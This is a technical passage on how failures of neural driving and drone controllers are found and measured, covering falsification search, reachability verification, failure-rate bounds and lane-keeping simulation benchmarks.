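Physical attacks can clearly defeat some commercial systems, but an attack's success against one system is poor evidence about how it will affect another. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Sato and colleagues demonstrated an altered object causing a crash through its effect on a real car's network.

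### Delay

At 20 m/s, a car travels 4 m in 200 milliseconds, so a command that takes this long to reach the wheels is based on the car's state 4 m earlier. A record of the policy's inputs and outputs would show no mistake.

Delay can also make a policy overcorrect. Suppose the example car points 0.5 degrees to the right, and the policy, which issues ten commands a second, always orders the turn that would remove the whole heading error in one step. Without delay, the car is straight after a tenth of a second. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, every command responds to the heading error of two steps earlier:

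next heading error = heading error − heading error two steps ago

If the error has been 0.5 degrees for the last few steps, its next values are 0, −0.5, −1, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 degrees. After 0.8 seconds it is four times its original size, and the swings keep growing. A policy that removes only a fifth of the error at each step stays stable under the same delay but corrects errors more slowly.

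The network's computing time can be a negligible part of the delay between sensing and acting. *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues, 2017) describes a drone with four rotors flown by a small policy that took 7 microseconds per step. A car at 20 m/s moves 0.14 mm in that time. Larger networks take longer, and the camera, data connections and actuators add further delays.

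Tests in a simulator can miss delays in computing commands. In the CARLA tests by Sahu and colleagues, the simulation paused after every twentieth of a second until the policy returned a command, so a policy that took a second to compute each command would have scored the same as an instant one.

### Oscillating commands

A policy can keep a machine on course while its commands jump rapidly up and down, because the machine's inertia averages out the fast changes. If the reward depends only on how closely the machine follows its target, a policy that switches the motors between high and low power gets the same reward as one that gives steady commands with the same tracking error. A simulated motor also doesn't overheat unless the simulator models its temperature.

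Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced oscillating commands in a very simple task. The policy had to move a single number to a target, and the ideal command was the distance still to go. Reinforcement learning instead tended to produce policies that pushed hard one way or the other, so their commands oscillated around the target. The researchers suspect that a policy that starts doing this early in training keeps doing it. They also found that networks were more prone to oscillation when they issued commands much faster than the system they controlled could respond.

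On real hardware, the oscillation wastes power and heats the motors. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) warns of overheating and mechanical failure. Neuroflight, an earlier neural flight controller that Mysore and colleagues worked with, could overheat a drone's motors or make the drone unflyable, even though its designers had tuned the reward heavily to encourage smooth control.

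Their remedy leaves the reward alone and adds two penalties to the training objective:

new objective = usual objective − a × (change from this command to the next) − b × (difference between the commands for two similar states)

The constants a and b set the strength of each penalty. The first penalty discourages sudden changes in the command over time, and the second discourages large changes in the command caused by a little sensor noise. Mysore and colleagues tested the method by flying a real quadrotor whose controller had to follow the rotation speeds a pilot requested.

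| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Average current (amperes) | Roughness of motor commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| First penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Second penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| Both penalties | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

The roughness score gives more weight to fast oscillations, so a lower score means smoother commands. With both penalties, the policy drew 79% less current than Neuroflight and its commands were 96% smoother, but its tracking error was 79% larger. Mysore and colleagues considered this error acceptable for flight. The conventional controller tracked better than any of the neural policies and drew about a third of Neuroflight's current.

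The comparison with Neuroflight does not fully isolate the effect of the penalties, because the new policies also used a simpler reward. However, it is unlikely to favor the new policies, since the results with penalties are averages over ten separately trained policies, all fit to fly, while the Neuroflight result comes from its designers' best policy.

Smoothing the commands with a filter after training can make control worse. When Mysore and colleagues filtered the output of a trained policy in the simple task, two kinds of filter caused some overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. A filter changes how the machine appears to respond, so the policy is in effect controlling a different machine from the one it trained on.

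### Actuator limits

Motors and steering systems can't follow every command. *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?* (2024) describes how a policy trained in simulation may command full thrust at one step and none at the next. This may work in simulation, but a real quadrotor can't change its thrust so abruptly and may become unstable. Rewarding smooth commands reduces the problem, but too strong a reward also prevents the quick manoeuvres that some tasks require.

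Limiting how fast an actuator can move can also protect the machine. In the system that Sato and colleagues attacked, the steering angle could change by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. If the software misread one camera image and commanded a 90-degree turn, the steering could move only 1.25 degrees before the next image arrived. At 72 km/h, the car would move at most 0.3 mm sideways in that time, so an attack had to cause errors on many images in a row.

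The same limit slows the recovery. Once the steering is 10 degrees off, returning it takes 0.4 seconds, and a car at 20 m/s travels another 8 m before its wheels are straight.

### How these causes combine

Feedback corrects many isolated errors, but it can't correct an error that the next observation repeats. In the road-patch attack, the false lane bends left, the car steers left, and the camera takes its next images from farther left. Sato and colleagues had to account for this change in viewpoint when they designed the attack.

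Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) warn in *RampoNN* that decisions in conventional control code that look harmless can add up to a failure, much as tiny steering errors carried the example car over the line. Several faults can also together use up one safety margin.

When the example car pointed 2 degrees to the right, it had to begin turning back within about 0.9 seconds to stay in its lane. Suppose glare hides the lane markings for 0.6 seconds, the command then takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, and the steering takes another 0.2 seconds to respond. With all three delays, the car begins to turn after 1.0 second and leaves its lane, with a peak offset of 0.91 m and a robustness value of −0.06 m. The car stays in its lane with any one or two of these delays, so an engineer who tested them separately or in pairs would have found no violation.

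## How are failures found, and how often do they occur?

Falsification programs search for violations by varying several conditions together, such as the three delays that put the example car over the line. They choose what to try next based on the robustness value, which falls below zero when a run breaks its specification.

### One falsification loop

The engineer first decides what the search may change and by how much. For the example car pointing 2 degrees to the right, this might be up to 0.6 seconds of glare and up to 0.2 seconds each of command delay and steering delay. The program picks a combination, simulates the run, computes the robustness value of "always, the offset stays below 0.85 m", changes the combination a little and simulates again. A search might go like this:

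| Simulation | Glare (s) | Command delay (s) | Steering delay (s) | Robustness value (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.29 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.22 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.08 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.01 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.06 |

The sixth run crosses the line, so the program stops and returns it as a counterexample, which the engineer can replay. The first five runs all stayed in the lane, so a pass-or-fail test would have given them the same result. Only about 0.4% of the possible combinations produce a violation, so a program that picked combinations at random would need about 260 simulations on average.

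Real scores rarely fall this steadily. A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck on a combination that scores lower than its neighbours but still satisfies the specification. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, use a standard remedy called simulated annealing, which sometimes continues from a worse combination. It does so with probability

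e^(−increase in robustness value / temperature)

The third run in the table scored 0.07 higher than the second. At a temperature of 0.1, the program would continue from the third run about half the time, and at 0.01 about once in a thousand times. The temperature falls during the search, so the program becomes less likely to accept such an increase in score.

The inputs can also be signals that vary during the run. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search sets the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three, and the simulator fills in the values between them. Full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds and a robustness value of +0.42. The car passes 120 later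 in that run, which the specification allows. Full throttle throughout gives a top speed of 120.2 within the 20 seconds and a robustness value of −0.21.

Robustness scores cannot guide a search where they are flat. Some requirements for the same car concern its gear, which is a whole number, so small changes to the throttle often leave the score unchanged. On one of these requirements, random sampling found a violation in only one of ten attempts, each with up to 1,500 simulations.

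### Random testing against guided search

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how much a guided search reduces the number of episodes needed to find one failure. Their policies, trained by reinforcement learning, drove a simulated racing car or kept a simulated humanoid standing. A failure was a collision with a wall or a fall. The search could choose the shape of the track or the humanoid's starting posture. The researchers tested five separately trained policies on each task.

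Random testing needed 1,000 episodes to find a failure in the median driving policy, while the guided search needed 5. For the humanoid, random testing needed 110,000 episodes and the guided search needed 33. The reported median reductions were 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid.

Random tests could easily miss the humanoid policy's falls. At a rate of one fall in 110,000 episodes, a tester needs about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one, more than the 300,000 used to train the policy.

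The researchers could observe only whether the policy failed, with no robustness value to guide the search. They trained a second network on failures from earlier in training, when the policy still fell often, to predict which starting conditions lead to a fall. The search then drew many random starting conditions, ran the policy on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed. It evaluated most starting conditions by prediction alone, which takes far less computation than simulation.

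This method assumes that the finished policy fails in ways related to its earlier failures, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient otherwise.

### Proxy programs

Shi and colleagues instead reduce the computation needed for each simulation. Their tool, Synthify, generates a small program of one or a few linear formulas that imitates the neural policy, then searches for violations using this proxy in place of the policy. If a violation found with the proxy does not occur with the real policy, Synthify uses that run to improve the proxy.

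They compared it with PSY-TaLiRo, an established tool that ran simulated annealing on the policy itself. The comparison covered eight simulated systems, including a quadcopter, a self-driving car and platoons of cars. Each tool had 50 trials per system. Each trial started from a random input and could try up to 100 variations of it.

Synthify found a violation in every trial, while PSY-TaLiRo found one in 54.5% of trials on average. PSY-TaLiRo's success rate was at least 96% on four systems, 42% on a fifth and zero on the other three. In a separate test with ten minutes per system, Synthify found 330 violations on average and PSY-TaLiRo found 42.

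Besides saving time, the proxy raised Synthify's success rate, which dropped to 51.7% without it, close to PSY-TaLiRo's. This may be because linear formulas respond more smoothly to small changes than a network does, which would give the search a clearer slope to follow, but the experiment didn't test this.

Synthify also searches for violations of different requirements. When a specification joins several requirements with "and", a search can keep finding violations of the easiest one. Synthify therefore targets one requirement, chosen at random 90% of the time and otherwise chosen as the most promising. The violations it found covered 84% of the separate requirements, compared with 35% for PSY-TaLiRo. Without this selection step, Synthify still succeeded in every trial but covered only 46% of the requirements.

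All the inputs came from the ranges used in training, so unfamiliar inputs didn't cause these violations. The policies had learned wrong commands for situations that their training was supposed to cover. However, the choice of systems made failures more likely to be found, because Shi and colleagues took them from a collection of 15 and left out the seven that had never violated their specifications in earlier experiments.

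### Coverage and likely failures

Programmers often measure a test suite by the share of a program's code that it runs. Coverage-guided testing applies this idea to neural networks by measuring, for example, how many neurons the tests activate. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying assumption that tests exploring more of a network's behaviour are more likely to reveal errors.

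A controller's inputs form a sequence, so a measure of its neurons' activity has to take time into account. FalsifAI, a tool that Zhang, Lyu and colleagues presented in 2022, tracks how neurons behave over a whole run. It combines a search for new patterns of activity with the usual search for lower robustness values, which helps when a search guided by robustness alone keeps returning to the same region.

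High coverage is weak evidence that a policy is safe, because a test can activate new neurons without bringing the plant closer to danger. The example car could drive safely down the middle of its lane while activating neurons that no earlier test had reached. Guo and colleagues, who reviewed 89 papers, list the relationship between coverage and the aims of testing among the field's open problems.

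Adaptive stress testing looks for violations that are likely to happen. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The tester chooses the disturbances at each step, such as sensor noise or the other pilot's manoeuvres, and learns from a score of roughly this form:

score = sum of log(probability of each disturbance) − penalty if the run ends without a violation

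The penalty is larger for runs that stay further from a violation. Suppose ten gusts of wind, drawn from a normal distribution, can push the example car over the line in two ways. In the first run, every gust has a strength of one standard deviation. In the second, five gusts have a strength of two standard deviations and the other five are calm. The total push is the same, but the log probabilities differ by 5, so the first run is about 150 times as likely. The method ranks the first run higher, whereas a search guided only by the robustness value ignores the difference in likelihood.

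An engineer must supply the probabilities, and if they are wrong, the search may return a very unlikely event as the typical failure. The probability of one failing run is also not the failure rate, because many other runs may fail.

### Language models as falsifiers

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced the search algorithm with a language model. The prompt contains the specification, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the ten most recent attempts, each with its score and the moment it came closest to violating the specification. The model proposes one new set of inputs, the simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt.

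In tests on 21 specifications from a research competition, gpt-5-mini beat or tied the best competing tool on 14. On six, it found a violation with its first simulation in all ten attempts. A numerical search has no scores to work from at that point, but a language model can infer from the words "throttle" and "speed" that full throttle makes a car go fast. On the car example, the smaller gpt-5-nano needed 25 simulations on average and failed once in ten attempts when it saw only numbers, but it succeeded every time, in an average of 1.4 simulations, when given the names and the specification.

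Only four of the 21 specifications concern systems with a neural controller, and the results on those four were much worse. The table gives successes out of ten attempts, with the average number of simulations in brackets. FReaK, the competition tool that did best on these four, builds a simpler model of the whole system and uses it to calculate which inputs to try.

| Specification | Random sampling | FReaK | Language model |
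|---|---|---|---|
| Neural controller, NN | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97.0) |
| Neural controller, NNβ | 0 | 10 (30.9) | 0 |
| Neural controller, NNx | 0 | 10 (192.3) | 10 (1.0) |
| Steam condenser, SC | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

The language model could run up to 100 simulations per attempt, and the other methods up to 1,500. The lower limit can't fully explain the language model's failures, because FReaK needed far fewer than 100 simulations on the specifications where the language model did worst. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues think the method works best when the names show how inputs affect outputs. In their tests, larger models with more reasoning generally did better, so a newer model might well improve these results.

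Each proposal from gpt-5-mini took about 82 seconds on the car example, so the method is worth using mainly when a simulation is slow or needs a lot of compute.

### Proof by reachable sets

Each simulation tests one starting point, so even a million runs without a failure leave other starting points untested. Formal verification covers a set of starting points at once. A reachability tool begins with a set of states, such as every offset within 10 cm of the lane centre combined with every heading error under 1 degree, and calculates a set that contains every state the controlled system could be in next.

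In each control period, the tool passes the set of states through the network layer by layer to get a range of possible commands. It then passes the states and commands through the equations of the plant to get the next set of states. If no set touches the unsafe set before the time limit, the tool has proved that no run from those starting points violates the specification.

The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so the tools enclose them in simpler, slightly larger shapes. These shapes contain every real run, so a proof that they avoid the unsafe set also holds for the real runs. But if a shape touches the unsafe set, the tool has to return "unknown", because the overlap may come from a real run or only from the extra space.

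The extra space can grow quickly. Suppose the example car has a heading error between −1 and 1 degree, and the policy commands a turn rate of −2 times that error, so between −2 and 2 degrees per second. Over a tenth of a second, every heading error shrinks to 0.8 times its size. A tool that tracks only the two ranges must allow for the worst combination, a heading error of 1 degree and a turn of 2 degrees per second that increases it. Its next range is therefore −1.2 to 1.2 degrees. After ten steps, the real errors are all below 0.11 degrees, but the calculated range extends more than 6 degrees on each side.

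Better tools keep track of how the command depends on the state, which removes most of this growth. They can also split the starting set. If the tool in the example handled left and right heading errors separately, its next range would be −1 to 1 degree, but it would need twice as many calculations. Splitting takes many more calculations when the state contains many numbers.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 benchmark systems, some with several controllers or starting conditions. Not every tool was tried on every problem.

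| Tool | Verified | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Of the 23 problems, 14 were proved safe by at least one tool, and seven others were found to have a violation by at least one tool. Five of those seven come from a single aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. The other two of the 23 problems, balancing a pole on a cart and docking a spacecraft, are undecided. CORA's 14 proofs include the pole problem, but only for a starting set with each dimension cut to 40% of its original size. immrax's results should be considered separately because it assumes that the controller updates continuously, and because elsewhere in their report Sasaki and colleagues list one of its two violations as verified.

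The spacecraft problem is a practical example of the growing range. Its simulations look stable, but the set of possible states that CORA calculates grows very rapidly over time. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only after halving the range of starting speeds in each direction.

A verified result can cover very little. In the cruise-control benchmark, which all four tools verified in under four seconds, the car ahead brakes suddenly and the policy must keep a safe distance. The proof covers five seconds of driving, with each car's starting speed known to within 0.2 m/s. The networks are also small. None has more than a thousand neurons or takes more than 12 numbers as input, whereas ALVINN's camera supplied 960 in 1989. These results are therefore weak evidence about policies that steer from camera images. Progress also looks slow, since the returning tools produced essentially the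 same verdicts as in 2025.

Training a controller on whole sets of states instead of single points can make it easier to verify. For a robot that must avoid an obstacle, CORA took 2 seconds to verify a controller trained this way and 412 seconds to verify an ordinary one.

### Properties of the network and properties of the loop

Some verification tools examine only the network. They might prove that the policy turns the car left whenever it is heading between 1 and 3 degrees too far to the right. But as the earlier lane example showed, a correct turn can come too late, and a few wrong commands can be harmless.

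In one of the competition's pendulum problems, the same network met or missed the requirement depending on how often the controller updated its command. With a new command every 0.05 seconds, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the pendulum reaches the required range of angles within half a second and stays there until the end of the one-second test. With continuous updates, immrax found a run that misses the deadline.

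VerSAILLE, a method that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer presented in 2024, turns a safety requirement for the whole control loop into one for the neural network alone. It starts from a control envelope, a rule defining which commands are acceptable in each state. Engineers first prove, without considering the neural network, that every controller that satisfies the rule keeps the plant safe. The method then converts the rule into a condition on the network's inputs and outputs, and a network verifier checks whether the network meets it.

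Suppose a car approaching a fixed obstacle can either accelerate at 2 m/s² or brake at 5 m/s², and chooses again every tenth of a second. It may accelerate only if it could still stop before the obstacle afterwards. At 20 m/s, accelerating for one period takes the car 2.0 m further and raises its speed to 20.2 m/s, and it then needs another 40.8 m to stop. The network must therefore command braking at 20 m/s whenever the obstacle is less than 42.8 m away. The limit is different at other speeds, and the verifier checks all the limits together.

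If the car can still stop at the start, it can still stop after every permitted command. The proof therefore holds for a drive of any length, unlike the cruise-control proof, which covers only five seconds. The result still depends on the model of the car, including the strength of its brakes.

A network that fails the check may still be safe in use. The envelope may be stricter than necessary, or the policy may never reach the state where it breaks the rule.

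### Failure rates

Suppose a policy completes n independent runs without a violation. If its true violation rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 runs without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.3% per run. If each run is 100 seconds of driving, about 28 hours of testing can't rule out a violation every nine hours or so. The combinations of delays that put the example car over the line make up 0.4% of all possible combinations, so 260 random tests would miss them all about a third of the time.

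Uesato and colleagues imagine a company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test for at least that distance to be reasonably confident that its cars are worth deploying. For 95% confidence, the 3/n rule requires 300 million miles without a crash. If the company changes the policy after a crash, the earlier miles are no longer direct evidence about the new version.

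The rule also requires test runs that resemble actual use. A thousand drives on one sunny route don't measure how often a policy fails in snow, and any errors in a simulator affect every drive run in it.

A falsification success rate is the share of trials in which a search finds at least one violation. Synthify can succeed in 100% of its trials even if the policy completes almost every ordinary run safely. The rate also depends on the tool. With the same policy on the lane-keeping system, PSY-TaLiRo succeeded in 0% of trials and Synthify in 100%. A search that finds nothing doesn't provide a 3/n bound on the failure rate, because its runs are neither independent nor typical of use.

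A search for failures can help estimate the real failure rate if the tester knows how much it favoured each situation. Suppose 1% of roads have a sharp bend, on which the policy crashes in 10% of runs, and it never crashes elsewhere. Its true crash rate is 0.1%. If the tester uses roads with sharp bends for half the runs, the policy crashes in 5% of all runs. Sharp bends are 50 times as common in the test as on real roads, so the tester counts each crash as one fiftieth of a crash, which gives the correct rate of 0.1%.

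Uesato and colleagues used this correction, called importance weighting, to estimate failure rates with far fewer episodes than random testing needs. The estimate is right on average only if every situation that can cause a failure could be selected and the tester knows how common each situation is in use. If sharp bends make up 3% of real roads instead of the assumed 1%, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the error.

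## How do neural policies take cars off the road in tests?

Lane keeping is the simplest driving task to test because it has only one requirement, that the car stay in its lane until the end of the road. The SBFT workshop (formerly SBST), which deals with automated searches for software faults, has hosted a competition on this task. Entrants write programs that generate roads, and a program scores well if it finds many different roads on which a simulated car leaves its lane.

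### Tests on generated roads

Each program describes a road as a list of points on a 200 by 200 m map. The competition software draws a smooth curve through the points, builds a flat two-lane road with grass on both sides, and has a car drive it in the BeamNG.tech simulator. The software rejects roads that cross themselves, bend too sharply or leave the map. Each program has three hours to find as many failures as it can.

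The competition uses two drivers. BeamNG.AI is rule-based and is given the shape of the whole road in advance. Dave-2 is a neural policy that turns each camera image into a steering angle. Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, trained Dave-2 by imitation on images and steering angles recorded while BeamNG.AI drove along the centre of the lane. They discarded the examples in which the car had left the lane, so the training data probably contained very few recoveries, which DAgger is designed to add.

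A run counts as a failure when the part of the car outside the lane exceeds a set tolerance. For Dave-2, which drove at up to 25 km/h, the tolerance was 10% of the car. A 1.8 m wide car parallel to the line would fail once it was more than 0.18 m over. BeamNG.AI drove at up to 70 km/h and had a tolerance of 85%, which would let the same car go 1.53 m over the line. Failure counts for the two drivers therefore can't be compared.

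*Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) describes the signal used for this check, the share of the car that is outside the lane at each moment. The signal is zero whenever the whole car is inside the lane, whether it is in the centre or about to touch the line. A search that used only this signal would have no guidance until the car had started to leave the lane.

The 2024 competition is the most recent one with figures for a neural driver. The table gives averages over six runs of each program, calculated from the counts in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024).

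| Road generator | Valid roads | Roads on which Dave-2 failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 198 | 16.8 | 8.5% |
| OptAngle | 242 | 3.0 | 1.2% |
| AmbieGenVAE | 223 | 2.3 | 1.0% |

The share of valid roads on which Dave-2 fails depends heavily on the program that chose the roads. In 2023, this share ranged from 0.1% to 4.7% across six programs tested with the same speed limit and tolerance. CRAG had the highest share in both years, and its share rose from 4.7% to 8.5% after its developers improved the program. These numbers are not estimates of how often Dave-2 would leave its lane on ordinary roads.

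The task changed in later editions. Entrants in *SBFT Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) had to select useful tests from an existing set, and those in *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) had to put recorded tests in the best order. Each edition received one entry. The recordings used in 2026 come from the rule-based driver, so they contain no new evidence about neural policies.

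### Which roads cause failures?

Biagiola and Klikovits grouped Dave-2's failures by the directions the road took, its sharpest bend, the variation in steering and the car's position in the lane. In an average run, the program CRAG found failures in 96% of the groups, compared with 35% for AmbieGenVAE and 13% for OptAngle. Dave-2 evidently had several kinds of weakness, and two of the three programs missed most of them.

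*The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,122 recorded tests of the rule-based driver BeamNG.AI, half of which ended in a lane departure. Road length and the number of left turns correlated most strongly with the outcome, at 0.71 and 0.59 in absolute value. Several measures of how far and how unevenly the car steered had correlations of about 0.4. The steering might be a result of the departure rather than its cause, since a car leaving its lane tends to steer hard. BeamNG.AI also drives as close to the speed limit as it can, so its failures may come from speed more often than those of Dave-2.

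Even the share of these recordings that show failures is uncertain. In *ICST Tool Competition 2025*, Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025) found that about 38% of randomly selected tests from the collection failed. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues included every failing test they found, about 3,060 out of more than 32,000, or about 9%. A difference in tolerance could explain the gap.

Real cars also have trouble in bends. *OpenLKA* (2025) recorded lane-keeping systems in cars on the market and found that they drifted further from the lane centre in tighter bends. In the sharpest ones they drifted almost 1.5 m, compared with the example car's margin of 0.85 m. For the same curvature, the drift differed between entering and leaving a bend, so the car's position depended on what it had just done as well as on the road ahead.

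### Recorded data and closed-loop driving

Instead of letting a policy drive, engineers can show it recorded images and compare its output with what the human driver did, which is much cheaper. Researchers call this open-loop or offline testing because the policy's commands never move the car. The results can be a poor predictor of how the policy drives.

When every command turned the example car 0.2 degrees per second too far to the right, the car crossed the line after about five seconds. If the same errors had alternated between right and left, their average size on recorded data would have been identical, but the car would have moved less than 2 cm sideways in that time.

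Offline safety scores can also mislead. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a driving model called LAW avoided collisions in 100% of offline tests, but only because its plans barely moved the car. Two versions of another model, ReCogDrive, received further training, one on recordings and the other in closed loop. Offline, the first avoided collisions in 77% of tests and the second in 53%. An engineer with only these scores would choose the first version, although offline tests don't measure how either version drives.

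*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of test on a basic manoeuvre, turning at a junction. It tested six published end-to-end models on 269 turns from AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, three simulators that reconstruct scenes from recordings of real drives. Four of the models also had scores on NAVSIM, where a model plans the next four seconds of driving from a recorded moment. On NAVSIM, the four models' plans for turns succeeded 86% to 95% of the time under a strict rule. When the same models had to drive the turns themselves, they passed 9% to 68% of them under a more lenient rule.

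The table gives the percentage of turns passed. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 are vision-language-action models.

| Driver | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| AutoVLA | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| DrivoR | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| WA-JEPA | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66 | 28 | 42 |
| garage | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| Replay of the human drive | 100 | 89 | 88 |

The human replays show that a few of the failures may come from the simulators or the scoring, but those failures can't account for most of the gap.

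Between 38% and 48% of the failed turns, depending on the simulator, ended with the car leaving the road. Only about 10% ended in a collision with another vehicle for which the model was at fault. In the rest, the car drove past the turn, stopped, or never reached the junction. On Odyssey, WA-JEPA, DrivoR and garage passed 87% to 91% of straight stretches that were the same length as the turns.

NAVSIM misses these failures because it tests only situations that the human driver reached or came close to. Gao and colleagues checked where garage's plan would put the car after two seconds in AlpaSim junctions. When garage planned from the human driver's positions, this point lay outside a 1 m wide corridor around the human path on 2% to 3% of images. When it planned from positions it had reached by itself, the point lay outside the corridor on 12% of images. The network and the turns were the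 same in both cases, and the compounding-error argument predicts this increase.

A closed-loop benchmark can also hide the problem if it combines everything into one score. On HUGSIM's own scale, garage and WA-JEPA both score 0.46, although one passes 51% of turns and the other 68%. Most HUGSIM scenarios add scripted vehicles, some of which steer towards the car, and the replayed human drive scores only 0.15 when they are present. The score therefore depends mainly on how a model reacts to this traffic, and failing a turn lowers it only slightly.

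### Small heading errors in a turn

Gao and colleagues had each model drive every HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starts. For most models, 23% to 41% of the turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others. The approach to the junction rarely explained the difference. Ten metres before the junction, in four out of five drives the car's heading was within 2 degrees of that in the successful drives, yet two in five of those drives still failed. The successful and failed drives diverged only inside the junction, where the failing car's heading drifted and the model didn't correct it.

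To test whether heading errors cause failures, researchers rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to turns that a model normally passed. This made the garage model fail 3 of 17 turns and WA-JEPA fail 14 of 44, but each model failed only when the car was rotated to one particular side. A car that keeps a 4-degree heading error for 20 m drifts 1.4 m sideways, enough to leave many lanes.

For comparison, moving the car 5 cm sideways without turning it caused one failure in 176 runs. A shift of this size is realistic, because following a wrong plan for half a second inside a junction moved the car at most 10 cm and turned it by 3 to 6 degrees. But it is too small to show that position is unimportant in general.

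For turns that a model had failed, the reverse experiment rotated each of the model's plans, typically by less than 2 degrees, to cancel the car's heading error. This fixed 7 of garage's 10 failed turns on AlpaSim and 20 of 42 failed turns by three models on Odyssey. Rotating the plans by the same angle in a random direction fixed none of the 10 and one of the 42. Heading errors therefore seem to cause about half of these failures. However, calculating the corrections required the recorded human path, which a car on the road wouldn't have.

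Closed-loop training helped OpenPilot's lane-keeping model, which isn't designed for such turns. The researchers retrained 5% of its parameters. On AlpaSim, training on recordings raised its pass rate from 19% to 51%, and DAgger, which adds examples from states the policy itself has reached, then raised it to 76%. The pass rate also rose from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, where the model had received no training. Without the examples DAgger adds, the final rates were 9 to 15 points lower.

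Artificial examples of recovery were less useful. After further training on them, the policy corrected 23 of 27 errors the researchers deliberately introduced, compared with 14 for a version trained just as long without new data. But it passed no more turns when driving normally. The introduced errors apparently differed too much from the policy's own mistakes, a mismatch that limits the use of deliberate disturbances in imitation learning.

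### The ABZ 2025 highway study

A car that follows its lane perfectly can still hit the car in front. The ABZ 2025 conference, on formal methods for software, set a case study on this problem in which a neural policy controls a car on a highway in the simulator highway-env and has to avoid collisions. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) analysed the version with a single straight lane in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*.

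They first used KeYmaera X, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to establish which commands are safe. Their model assumes the worst about braking. The car in front may brake as hard as any car can, while the policy's own car may have only the weakest braking that the specification allows. Before reaction time is added, the policy's car is safe behind another if

own position + own speed² / (2 × weakest braking) + car length < front car's position + front car's speed² / (2 × strongest braking)

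The policy may hold its speed or accelerate only if it could still brake in time at its next command. KeYmaera X proved that any controller following this rule avoids a collision on a drive of any length.

Prebet and colleagues then found that the policies supplied with the case study did not use the commands described in its specification. In these policies, the "brake" command lowered a target speed by one step. If a car was driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" changed the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerated. They therefore trained a new network whose three commands directly braked, held the speed or accelerated.

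The researchers checked this network with NCubeV, a verification tool that can list every set of inputs for which a network breaks a rule. After 3.6 hours, it returned 14,917 such sets, called counterexample regions, each with one example input from which the researchers could start a simulation. They found 538 crashes when the car in front drove as it normally does in highway-env, and braking would have prevented all of them. They found 3,593 crashes when the car in front made an emergency stop.

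With one simulation per region, only 3.6% of simulations ended in a crash in normal traffic and 24% in an emergency stop. Breaking the rule does not always cause a crash because the rule is designed for the worst case. A policy that breaks it once may still brake at the next step, or the car in front may never brake hard.

Prebet and colleagues blame the training environment for much of the unsafe behaviour. Cars in highway-env rarely stop suddenly, so the policy had little training on sudden stops. Training also seems to have covered only a small part of the possible starting positions.

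The third problem was that the policy's car always had the strongest braking in training, although the specification allows weaker braking. With the stopping distances from the earlier example, the policy's car may need 40 m to stop from 20 m/s while the car in front needs 25 m, so the gap between them must be more than 15 m, even without any reaction time. If both cars have the stronger brakes, as in training, the rule doesn't require this gap. A policy could therefore learn to drive 15 m too close without this ever causing a crash in training.

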